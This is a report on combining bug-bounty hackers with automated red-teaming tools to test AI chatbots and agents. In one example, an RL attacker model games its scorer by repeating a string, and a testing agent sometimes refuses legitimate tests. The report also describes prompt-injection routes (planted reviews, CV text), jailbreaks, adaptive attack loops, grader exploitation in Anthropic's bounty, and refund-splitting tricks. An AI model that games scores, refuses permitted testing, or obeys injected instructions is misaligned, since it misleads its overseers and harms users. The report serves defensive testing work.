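# Combining Ethical Hackers with Automated Testing to Find Flaws in AI Systems

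## What the partnerships are and what they test

In September 2024, Hackrate and SplxAI agreed to offer their services together (SplxAI, 2024). Hackrate is a Hungarian company that gives clients access to a community of ethical hackers, and SplxAI's software attacks AI systems automatically. Under the agreement, a business can have both ethical hackers and automated tests examine the same chatbot or other AI product.

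Ethical hackers, or security researchers, look for security flaws with the owner's permission and report what they find. Many reach clients through bounty platforms, companies such as Hackrate, HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti and YesWeHack that run reward programmes on the clients' behalf. The partnerships combine their work with automated red teaming, in which programs generate attacks on an AI system, run them and score the responses. Companies that sell the combination say software can work through thousands of known attacks while people concentrate on whatever it misses. Most published accounts of the partnerships come from these companies, so it matters who measured any given figure.

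### Disclosure programmes, bounties, pentests and AI red teaming

Organisations had several ways of inviting outsiders to attack their systems long before they began testing chatbots. The most basic is a vulnerability disclosure programme, a published policy on how outsiders may test and where they should send reports. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), made such policies compulsory for federal civilian agencies. Each agency must name the systems open to testing, state which kinds of testing it allows, accept anonymous reports and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research, a promise known as safe harbor. The agency owes the reporter no money, and CISA suggests stating this in the policy.

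A bug bounty adds payment, which CISA (2024) describes as a financial incentive for public researchers to search specific systems for vulnerabilities. The organisation pays only for valid findings of the kinds it has listed. Some bounties are open to everyone and others only to selected researchers. In its 2020 directive, CISA warned that money can attract more low-quality submissions and noted that organisations often hire platforms to help with triage, which means checking reports for validity, duplication and severity.

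In a penetration test, or pentest, the client hires particular people to attack an agreed target. One definition in the *penetration testing* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes assessors, "typically working under specific constraints", trying to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. Time is usually the tightest constraint, because the client is paying for it. Jisc's *Penetration testing*, a guide from the British education sector's technology body, notes that testers usually charge by the day. The number of flaws they find therefore has little effect on the bill.

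AI red teaming is the newest and loosest of these terms. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry defines it as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of the system's developers. The lexicon of the US Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO, calls it an "evolving term" for various testing exercises. A buyer who orders "AI red teaming" therefore still has to ask what the seller will do. In *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, Rice, Sherrets and Prins describe a hybrid format in which a selected team works for a limited time, as in a pentest, and earns part of its pay through bounties. Unlike an outside attacker, the testers cannot start without information about the system, because somebody must first decide what the AI is for and which outcomes would count as failures. Testers are also asked for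 explicit consent, since the work can involve hours of reading offensive material.

| | Who tests | For how long | What the client pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure programme | Anyone who follows the policy | No end date | Usually nothing |
| Bug bounty | The public, or selected researchers | Often no end date | Each valid finding |
| Pentest | A commissioned team | An agreed period | The testers' time |
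| AI red teaming in HackerOne's format | 15 to 25 selected hackers | 15 to 60 days, occasionally without an end date | A fixed fee for taking part, plus rewards for results |

Even officials use the terms inconsistently. *Cybersecurity*, from the Congressional Research Service, reports that a 2020 US government memorandum counts both bounties and pentests as parts of a vulnerability disclosure programme.

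### A customer-service assistant and its weak points

An online shop might put an assistant on its website, built around a large language model that the shop rents from an AI developer. The shop gives the model a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the customer does not see. These include instructions to discuss only orders and products, and to grant no refund above 100 euros. A retrieval component searches the shop's policy pages, product reviews and old support tickets for passages relevant to the customer's question. The model can also call a refund tool, a function that takes an order number and an amount.

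When a customer types a message, the shop's server checks the login and joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the retrieved passages and the new message into one long text. The model continues that text with either an answer, which the browser displays, or a request to use the refund tool, which the server passes to the payment system. Each of these steps can go wrong in a different way.

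The model itself can produce things its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a clever customer might get the shop's assistant to explain how to make a weapon. Input that does this is called a jailbreak. A jailbreak has little to do with the shop, and the same one might work on any product built on the same model.

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. The injection is direct if a customer's message persuades the assistant to ignore the 100-euro limit. It is indirect if the attacker hides the instruction in material the model reads, such as a product review that the retrieval component fetches weeks later while the assistant is serving someone else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example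 of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which the attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model has no such separation. It only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

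Experts disagree about how jailbreaks and prompt injection relate. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", insists that they are separate (Willison, 2024). In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted instructions to untrusted input, whereas jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Yet OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also gives a practical reason to keep the terms separate. An application's builder can reduce prompt injection through the system prompt and input handling, while jailbreaks call for continuing changes to the model's training. In the example, the shop can work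 on prompt injection itself but depends on the AI developer to address most of the jailbreaking problem.

If the refund limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, anyone who overrides the prompt also removes the limit. OWASP's *AI security testing* guide therefore advises testers to bypass the model and send crafted requests straight to the software that guards the tool. If the payment system rejects a refund of 5,000 euros, a fooled model can do only limited damage. If it does not, the shop faces what David C describes as the worst case, in which the attacker might as well have direct access to the tool.

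Retrieval needs its own tests. OWASP recommends planting a test instruction in a document, letting the real pipeline take it in, and confirming that the search finds it before checking whether the model follows it. This lets the tester distinguish search failures from model failures. Retrieval can also violate permissions. If the search component fetches another customer's support ticket, OWASP counts that as a failure even if the model declines to reveal it, because the data has already gone where it should not.

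The ordinary web software around an AI system matters too, as a case involving the train operator Eurostar shows. Ross Donald of the British firm Pen Test Partners examined Eurostar's chatbot under the company's vulnerability disclosure programme. As CX Today reported in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, he found four flaws: a way around the guardrails, disclosure of internal information through prompt injection, a way to run scripts in the chat window, and conversation and message identifiers that the server did not properly verify. All four came from familiar web weaknesses. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, the chatbot properly validated only the most recent messages in a conversation, so an attacker could tamper with earlier ones. Eurostar replied that customer data was never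 at risk. SiliconANGLE (2025) likewise reported that the chatbot had no link to sensitive customer data. Pen Test Partners warned that the same flaws would become more serious if Eurostar added bookings or account access, while the shop's assistant already has a comparable capability in its refund tool.

### AI as the target and AI as the tool

Sellers use "AI pentesting" for two different services. SplxAI used it in 2024 for tests of generative AI applications, where the AI system is the target. The compliance firm Rhymetec and the security company XBOW announced an "AI pentesting solution" in which AI does the attacking (TechIntelPro, *Rhymetec & XBOW Launch AI Pentesting Solution*, 2025). XBOW's autonomous testing platform can target any software. A clearer name for this second service is an agentic pentest, a penetration test in which AI agents choose and carry out many of the steps.

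The partnerships between AI security firms and hacking communities mainly treat AI as the target. AI as a testing tool is still relevant, since an AI product is mostly ordinary software with a model inside. An agentic pentest of the shop's website might well find flaws of the Eurostar kind, and OWASP advises combining AI red teaming with conventional application testing because the two together find more than either alone. The same company can also be involved in both kinds of work. HackerOne sells AI red teaming, and ITPro's *Darktrace partners with HackerOne to bring AI to attack resistance* describes its alliance with the security firm Darktrace, whose AI maps a client's exposed systems for HackerOne's community to test. A press release that mentions hackers, AI and testing may describe either service, and a buyer can learn little about one from the results of the other.

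### Why AI systems strain the older model of testing

Bug bounties and penetration tests developed around the idea that a bug is a specific mistake in code, which a second person can reproduce from the report and a developer can then correct. Flaws in machine learning models fit this idea poorly. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, point out that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a model, so its flaws are often harder to identify precisely than those in conventional software, even though they can be easy to exploit.

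The most immediate difficulty is reproducing a reported flaw. Suppose a hacker reports that a certain message wins a refund above the limit, but the shop's staff try the message and get a refusal. Both may be right, because a language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. OWASP tells testers to run each test several times and report how often an attack succeeds instead of a single pass or fail. If an attack works once in twenty attempts on average, ten independent attempts will still miss it about 60 percent of the time, and an attacker can make far more than ten attempts on an assistant that serves thousands of customers a day.

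Testers also cannot list every possible input. A web form that expects a date can go wrong in a limited number of ways, but an assistant accepts any sentence in any language. David C warns against filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. Conversations add still more possibilities, and OWASP notes that a safeguard that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. A clean result therefore shows only that the attacks testers tried did not work.

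Results also go out of date quickly. If the AI developer releases a new version of the model, or the shop rewrites its system prompt, attacks that used to fail may start to work. OWASP advises testing with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product, and repeating the tests regularly. This is a problem for a pentest that ends in a report, because the client may have since changed the system it describes.

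Finally, the assistant can fail without any break-in, for example by insulting a customer or treating one group of customers worse than another. The severity of such failures depends on the setting. In OWASP's example, a car dealership's chatbot quotes a price, and the severity depends partly on whether the quote would legally bind the dealer. Conventional severity scales start from access to systems and data, so they give testers little help in judging this.

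### From OpenAI's bounty to a standard product

One early attempt to pay outsiders to find such harms predates ChatGPT. In 2021, HackerOne and Twitter held a public review at the DEF CON hacker conference, inviting participants to look for bias in Twitter's image-cropping algorithm. Rice and colleagues report that the review confirmed several biases.

OpenAI was the first large AI chatbot company to open a bounty, and it chose a narrower scope. On 11 April 2023 OpenAI (2023) launched a programme on Bugcrowd with rewards from $200 to $20,000. It rewarded 14 vulnerabilities on the first day, at an average of $1,287.50, according to Bugcrowd data reported by SC Media. The bounty covered the software around the model but left out most of what was new about the model. Jailbreaks earned no reward, and OpenAI sent model safety issues to a separate form, arguing in the launch rules, which TechTarget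 quoted, that they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

Platforms began to sell a service for the part that OpenAI had left out. HackerOne's playbook appeared soon after the October 2023 US executive order on AI, which had called for red teaming. By then, by its own count, more than 90 hackers had taken part in the company's AI engagements. On 5 September 2024, two days after the Hackrate and SplxAI announcement, HackerOne expanded its reseller network. *Global enterprises gain expanded access to HackerOne's solutions portfolio* (Alsop, 2024) lists AI red teaming, vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and pentests as services those resellers could now offer. Larger security companies later bought into the automated half of the market. In November 2025, Zscaler announced that it had acquired SplxAI, by then renamed SPLX (Zscaler, 2025).

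OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty for safety and abuse risks, including some prompt injection, but limited jailbreak testing to occasional private campaigns. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who discover a jailbreak still have no safe and reliable way to tell the company concerned.

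## How automated testing of an AI system works

Automated red teaming tools differ in how they choose their attacks, but most runs follow roughly the same steps. The online shop's assistant is again the example.

### One run from start to finish

The tester first connects the testing software to the assistant. Microsoft, which publishes the free toolkit PyRIT, lists several ways to do this, from calling a model directly to operating a website through an automated browser. A message sent directly to the model skips the shop's login, filters and retrieval component. OWASP therefore tells testers to use the system's own interface, so that the test includes the protections a real attacker would face. Testing for indirect prompt injection requires another connection, because the software has to place text where the assistant will later read it, such as in a product review. OWASP says this may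 require a special testing interface that sends the text along the same route as real untrusted data.

Next, the software needs a description of what the assistant is for and what it can do. The tester can write one, such as "The assistant answers questions about orders, searches policy pages and can refund up to 100 euros." Some software tries to gather this information itself. *An Automated Approach to Red Teaming Language Models and AI Applications*, a post on the security company Palo Alto Networks' community site, describes a first stage in which the software sends the target harmless messages to find out its purpose, its abilities and how it refuses requests. The software then uses the answers to draft attack goals and criteria for success.

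The tester also chooses which threats to cover. For the shop, these might be unauthorised refunds, leaks of other customers' data and offensive replies. The shop may not mind, however, if someone gets its assistant to write a poem. OWASP suggests removing attacks the owner would accept, but keeping them on file in case the owner's view changes.

The software then draws attacks from a library of published ones, has a language model write new ones, or does both. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a research system of the same name that writes its own. One component splits a broad category such as hate speech into narrower themes and settings, and another writes test cases for each. Library attacks usually need tailoring, since a general collection is unlikely to contain anything about this shop's refund tool. The software can also create variants of each attack by swapping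 in synonyms, translating it or encoding it in another format.

The testing software sends each attack several times because the AI system's replies vary. Some attacks take a single message, while others build up over a conversation, and for these the software has to write each new message based on the last reply.

OWASP recommends scoring each attack with its own detection method where possible. If an attack is meant to extract a phone number, the software can search the reply for a run of digits. If it is meant to trigger an action, the software can monitor the assistant's tools instead of its text. In the shop, any refund above 100 euros counts as a successful attack, whatever the assistant tells the customer. Insults and dangerous advice are harder to detect this way, so many testing programs pass those replies to a judge model, a language model that classifies the attack as successful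 or not, sometimes incorrectly.

A run might produce 60 successful refund messages that all depend on the same missing check in the payment system. The shop needs only one repair, so a useful report groups them into one finding, with an example and the number of tries that worked. Many tools also match findings to published lists of AI risks, such as OWASP's top ten for language model applications. OWASP also wants the report to name the threats that nobody tested, since a reader could otherwise assume the system had passed those tests.

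After the shop fixes the assistant, the tester runs the attacks again, preferably with new variations in case the fix only blocks the old wording. The rerun should also include ordinary customer questions, because an assistant that refused every request would pass all the security tests but be useless to customers.

### How software adapts its attacks

A simple tool works through its list of attacks and stops. More advanced tools use each result to improve the next attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, describes this as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising candidates and updates its approach before proposing more. Human attackers follow the same loop, but the table covers only the automated methods.

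| Method | Propose | Score | Select and update | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Take the next prompt on the list | Check the response | None | Send text and read replies |
| Search | Rewrite earlier attempts | Rate how close each attempt came | Keep the best attempts as material for the next round | Send text and read replies |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model writes an attempt | Turn the response into a numerical reward | Adjust the attacker model to favour what earned high rewards | Replies, and often the probabilities behind them |
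| Gradient methods | Calculate which changes of token should help | Measure how likely the unwanted answer has become | Keep the best changes and repeat | The model's internal parameters |

A fixed set of prompts can only reveal weaknesses to attacks that somebody has already written down. If the assistant resists all 500 prompts in a public collection, it may be robust, or its developer may have trained it on those prompts. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences that block nearly every attack in public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks, and their adaptive attacks got past all 12 defences they examined.

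In the researchers' search method, a language model reads a sample of earlier attempts, with their scores and feedback, and writes eight new ones per round. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no score would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The program groups attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best in each group, so that it doesn't fill up with near-copies of one success. The search can work from the target's replies alone, but against filters the researchers also gave it the filter's confidence score, which a customer of the shop would not see.

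In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model made five attempts per session, reading the response and score after each one. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each test sample and used the results to adjust the attacker model. They also gave it the methods section of the paper describing each defence. The general approach can work from replies alone, but their scoring used the probabilities that the target model assigned to particular words, which many commercial chatbots do not reveal.

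Gradient methods need the most access because the program uses the model's parameters to estimate how changing each token would affect the chance of the unwanted answer. Nasr and colleagues report that one well-known version takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to tune a passage of only 20 tokens, and they still consider such methods unreliable against language models. The shop could not use one directly on its assistant because it rents the model and cannot see the parameters.

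All the adaptive methods depend on good scoring. In one experiment, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This earned high scores but revealed almost nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had exploited the scoring in this way.

### Three ways to count success

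Attack success rate can mean several things. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per test case is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. The rate per target is the share of tested systems on which at least one attack succeeds.

Suppose a retailer tests four assistants. Each faces five test cases, and the software tries each case ten times. These are invented results:

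| Assistant | Attempts | Successful attempts | Test cases | Test cases with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 50 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Product search | 50 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Returns | 50 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Staff helpdesk | 50 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All four | 200 | 16 | 20 | 6 |

The success rate is 8 percent per attempt (16 of 200), 30 percent per test case (6 of 20) and 75 percent per target (3 of 4). All three figures are accurate, but a company selling protection might prefer to report the 8 percent, while a company selling tests might prefer the 75 percent.

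The success rate per test case also depends on the number of tries. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack with a 5 percent chance per try has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries. A tester can therefore raise the rate by repeating the same attacks, without finding new ones.

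Published studies also count results differently. Zhou and colleagues counted each test case once, based on whether the judge model classified the response to the modified version of that case as harmful. Nasr and colleagues divided successful submissions by all submissions in the human contest they ran alongside their automated attacks.

Neither figure shows how much work each success took. Zhou and colleagues compared AutoRedTeamer with earlier methods, including PAIR and TAP, on a standard set of harmful requests. PAIR and TAP each succeeded on 60 percent of test cases against Llama-3.1-70B, but PAIR needed 26 model calls per test case and TAP needed 762. The models tested are now old, and the researchers were testing competitors to their own system, but the gap shows why a buyer should ask for the number of model calls along with the success rate.

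### Current tools and their owners

PyRIT is a modular Python toolkit for security teams that write their own tests. Microsoft divides it into datasets of prompts, attacks that run the test, converters that alter the prompts, targets that receive them, and a scoring engine. A memory component stores the conversations and results. Users can swap any part for another, and the target can be something other than a model. For example, PyRIT can test indirect prompt injection by writing to a storage account that the AI system will read later. Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* explains that members of Microsoft's AI Red Team develop the toolkit. It also has a graphical interface for people who test by hand.

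NVIDIA's garak works more like a ready-made scanner. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares the tool to nmap, a common tool for scanning computer networks. Its probes simulate attacks, and its detectors check the model's outputs for signs that an attack worked. Some probes use fixed prompts and others adapt. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, recommends it to teams that have built an internal chatbot on an open-weight model and want to run a first scan on hardware they already own.

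Promptfoo is a tool for developers who want to test an application as they build it. The company behind it says it can compare models side by side, look for vulnerabilities and run checks automatically whenever developers change the software. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company and continue the open-source project, and Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI. Customers who use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' models are therefore using a tool that OpenAI owns. They can inspect its code, but OWASP's 2024 review listed a separate proprietary licence for the red teaming folder. Anyone planning to modify that part should check the current terms. OpenAI also offers enterprises a managed red teaming service, according to its *Red teaming* documentation.

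One commercial example is SPLX, which belonged to SplxAI until Zscaler bought the company. Its entry in the CybersecTools directory, *Zscaler SPLX Automated AI Red Teaming*, lists more than 25 prebuilt probes and the option to add custom ones or upload a client's own attack prompts. The platform imitates both ordinary users and attackers, accepts voice, images and documents, and matches results to regulations such as the EU AI Act. The entry describes these features but doesn't indicate how many flaws the platform finds.

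Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) gives the position on 9 November 2026, with release dates from the code-hosting site GitHub:

| Tool | Owner | Licence or price | Latest release listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Open source (MIT) | 4 September 2026 |
| garak | NVIDIA | Open source (Apache 2.0) | 16 October 2026 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Open source (MIT); community edition free up to 10,000 probes a month | 25 October 2026 |
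| SPLX | Zscaler | Price not published | None |

In some newer systems, an AI agent runs the testing tools. The operator describes a goal in plain language, and the agent picks the attacks, runs them and writes up the findings. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) reports a trial by the security firm Dreadnode, in which one operator used the firm's agent to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 harmful goals and had a reported success rate of 85 percent. Dreadnode acknowledges that a full assessment would take days. Llama Scout was also a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models. The model behind the agent also sometimes mistakes a legitimate test for a harmful request and refuses to help.

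### Where automation helps and where it fails

Speed is the most obvious advantage of automated testing. According to OODA Loop, the head of Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote in 2024 that PyRIT had let his team generate several thousand malicious prompts for one of the company's Copilot systems and score the responses in hours instead of weeks. This is Microsoft's own account of a single exercise, and it includes no count of the flaws found.

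Software is also good at repetition. It can find an attack that works only occasionally by sending it fifty times, and it can repeat an entire test overnight when the AI developer releases a new model version. A fixed prompt set is useful here despite its limits, because the tester can compare the new results directly with the old ones and see, for example, whether an attack that failed last month now works.

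The results still depend heavily on the information the software has about its target. If nobody mentions the refund tool, the software may spend the whole run trying to provoke rude replies. A preliminary chat with the assistant helps only if the assistant reveals what it can do, and the shop may have instructed it not to. The report could then look thorough but omit the most expensive risk.

It is harder to give a detector business context. Suppose the assistant refunds 90 euros for a parcel that the customer has received. A detector that looks for refunds above 100 euros would not flag it, but someone who knows how the shop handles returns would recognise the fraud immediately. The tester can add a rule for this case only after somebody has thought of the case.

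Automated testing can also produce many attacks with little variety, since a thousand rewordings of one trick still test mainly that trick. AutoRedTeamer is designed to avoid this with an agent that searches recent research papers for new attacks, combines their ideas, writes the code and adds the attacks that pass a trial to a library. This keeps the library more current, but the new attacks are still based on published research.

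Adaptive methods quickly become expensive. At the rates Zhou and colleagues measured, 200 test cases would take about 5,200 model calls with PAIR and more than 150,000 with TAP. The shop would pay for many of those calls each time it ran the test. It might reasonably run a cheap fixed set of tests after every change and save the adaptive attacks for major releases.

Finally, testing can do damage if the software is connected to the live shop. A refund attack may send real money, and thousands of messages may slow the service for customers. Planted instructions can also outlast the test. OWASP advises checking that deleting a document also removes its entry in the search index and any stored copies, since otherwise the assistant could retrieve a tester's fake review weeks later while helping a real customer. Using a separate copy of the system with a dummy payment service avoids most of these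 problems, provided its model, prompts and permissions match the live version.

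## What ethical hackers contribute

HackerOne counted more than 750 active hackers in its community who specialised in attacking or testing AI when it published its AI red teaming playbook. Rice and colleagues recommend only 15 to 25 people for one engagement, so someone has to choose the testers, check that they are suitable and tell them enough about the product to test it well.

### From a community to a test team

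Open programmes do little to select their participants. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public online competitions for people at all levels of experience. This can attract talented people whom no recruiter would have approached, along with many who contribute little. In a November 2026 Help Net Security interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO*, HackerOne's chief executive Kara Sprague says that bounty programmes now limit how many reports a hacker can submit, based on their track record, and reserve some targets for private groups.

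Organisers can also choose participants from a pool of applicants. For a bounty that the AI developer Anthropic ran with HackerOne, the organisers invited 405 of 800 applicants. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, list three criteria: available time, red-teaming experience and demonstrated ethical judgement. The group included university professors, experienced contractors and motivated newcomers.

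In *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, Cha, Lugo and Tan describe how the software company Salesforce tested an AI coding tool, first with its own employees and then with an outside firm. Employees noticed, for example, that the tool might use gender in code that predicts what customers will buy. Salesforce recommends that clients choose outside testers who have a successful record in the client's field and know its products and terminology well.

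Identity checks get less attention in these accounts. HackerOne's playbook calls for testers aged 18 or over but doesn't describe how the company confirms a tester's age or name. A client whose testers will handle an unreleased product or personal data should ask which checks the platform makes. Even carefully selected testers may not all use their access for testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 paper, excluded from its totals anyone whose queries the safeguards rarely blocked, because some of them might have joined to use the model for free.

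The chosen testers then need a briefing. HackerOne works with the client to establish the AI's purpose, where it runs, and which safety features and limitations it already has. The online shop would tell its testers about the refund tool and the 100-euro limit, and give them test accounts. Salesforce also advises clients to show testers examples of good and bad attack prompts, review samples of their work during testing, and focus on one product or a few risks. Anthropic found that giving testers sample questions and the rubrics for grading answers improved their reports.

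Most of HackerOne's engagements are private and run for a fixed period. In the playbook's main example, 18 testers produced 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and more than 100 in two weeks. If the total was close to 100, the pace fell to about six a day after the first day, perhaps because the testers found the easiest flaws first. The playbook doesn't name the product or rate the findings by severity, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether a smaller team or software would have done as well.

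### The advantages claimed for people

Most claims about what people do better than software come from companies that sell access to hackers. The example of the shop's assistant shows what those claims would mean in practice.

People can think of attacks that nobody has written down. A hacker might notice that customers can add a gift message to an order, and wonder whether the assistant would treat the message as an instruction. Automated tests that cover only product reviews would miss this. One person's idea can also work in many settings. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one participant in Gray Swan's late 2025 competition, all of which presented the conversation as a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The general trick was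 already familiar, however, so this is better evidence of skilful adaptation than of invention.

Sprague thinks people have the clearest advantage in finding ways to abuse business rules. Suppose a customer splits a false claim for 240 euros into three requests for 80 euros each. Each refund falls within the assistant's limit, but the shop loses 240 euros. Finding this flaw requires some understanding of the limit's purpose. Sprague says a model can help test such cases once someone has supplied the context.

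Several harmless behaviours can also add up to a serious flaw. The assistant might confirm that an email address has an account, list pending orders and change a delivery address on request. Each is ordinary customer service, but without proper identity checks a thief could combine them to redirect a stranger's parcel. Sprague thinks finding such chains is easier to automate than finding business logic flaws, because models are getting better at searching for combinations.

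Ethical hackers' knowledge of languages and professions helps them judge replies as well as write attacks. A Hungarian speaker may recognise an insult that an English-speaking tester would miss, and a pharmacist may notice that the assistant has recommended a dangerous combination of two supplements. Switching language alone seems to be a weak attack. In the late-2025 competition, attempts that used multilingual text succeeded 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for the most successful strategy.

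Finally, people can judge consequences. Testers might get the assistant to write a rude poem and, in another test, to confirm that a named person has ordered a pregnancy test. A simple automated score would count both as successes, although the second could do far more harm. Sprague adds that deciding what to fix first involves competing business demands, and that someone has to take responsibility for the decision.

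She argues more broadly that adding more models doesn't necessarily bring the same range of ideas as adding people, especially if the models learned from similar data and examine the same targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on an earlier Gray Swan competition, offers some indirect support. It reports that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. But those models were the targets, and models that share weaknesses could still differ as attackers.

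Sprague's evidence is a HackerOne survey in which 72 percent of researchers named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. She calls it "suggestive rather than conclusive", since it shows where hackers are finding opportunities but not how long people will keep an advantage over models. Her company also has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Anthropic's bounty on its Constitutional Classifiers

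Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block content forbidden by a written set of rules, the constitution. The version in the first HackerOne bounty covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its training data included software-generated attacks, so the bounty tested whether people could get past a defence that automated red teaming had helped to build.

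Sharma and colleagues asked the hackers to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a forbidden area. They supplied ten questions and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many the jailbreak got the system to answer. An answer counted if, according to a grading model, it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards usually gave. For most of the programme, hackers could learn which answers had passed and then try once more. They also received a description of the system's architecture, which an ordinary attacker would not have.

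About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The researchers used activity logs and a survey to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is therefore cautious. Anthropic paid $95,000, or roughly $20 per estimated hour.

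None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report contained answers to more than five. By that standard, the most successful hacker's reports together contained answers to only six.

This was a good result for the defence, but the tested system would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. Many of the best reports also exploited the grading. Some hackers reworded the questions to be nearly harmless, while others produced very long answers that scored points through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm. The hackers found weaknesses in the scoring and the surrounding software, which were not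 the intended targets.

Anthropic continued the bounty with new versions of the classifiers, eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System tested | Queries from hackers | High-risk attacks found | Share of live traffic refused |
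|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the output together with the input | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The earlier design is the same kind of system that withstood the attacks in the first bounty, but this version refused far fewer ordinary requests. This time, four of the attacks got the system to answer all eight questions, so the first result evidently did not carry over to a version that customers could comfortably use.

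Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk attack, which took its finder 30 hours. This version had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per query, but that is weak evidence that it improves on the two-stage version. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce between one and two high-risk attacks on average.

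A bounty can also miss flaws that other people find. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A client that offers a large reward and receives no serious reports should therefore be careful about assuming the system is safe.

### Gray Swan's agent competitions

Anthropic's bounty focused on one defence, while in Gray Swan's competitions many people attack many targets. Gray Swan ran the first large competition for AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Participants attacked agents that had simulated tools, without knowing which model they were facing. In one scenario, a medical assistant was forbidden to reveal other patients' records. In another, a sales agent had to keep the price of insulin below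 a legal maximum.

Automated judges assessed the attacks first, and participants could appeal to human experts. Prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a target. Gray Swan held a follow-up in late 2025, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
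| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt (calculated from the rows above) | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the spring competition, participants got every model to break its rules on every targeted behaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average success rate of 12.7 percent, which is higher than the 3.4 percent in the table because the paper counts successes per user session instead of per attempt. Per session, indirect prompt injection succeeded 27.1 percent of the time and direct attacks 5.7 percent. The shop therefore has reason to test planted product reviews at least as thoroughly as customers' own messages.

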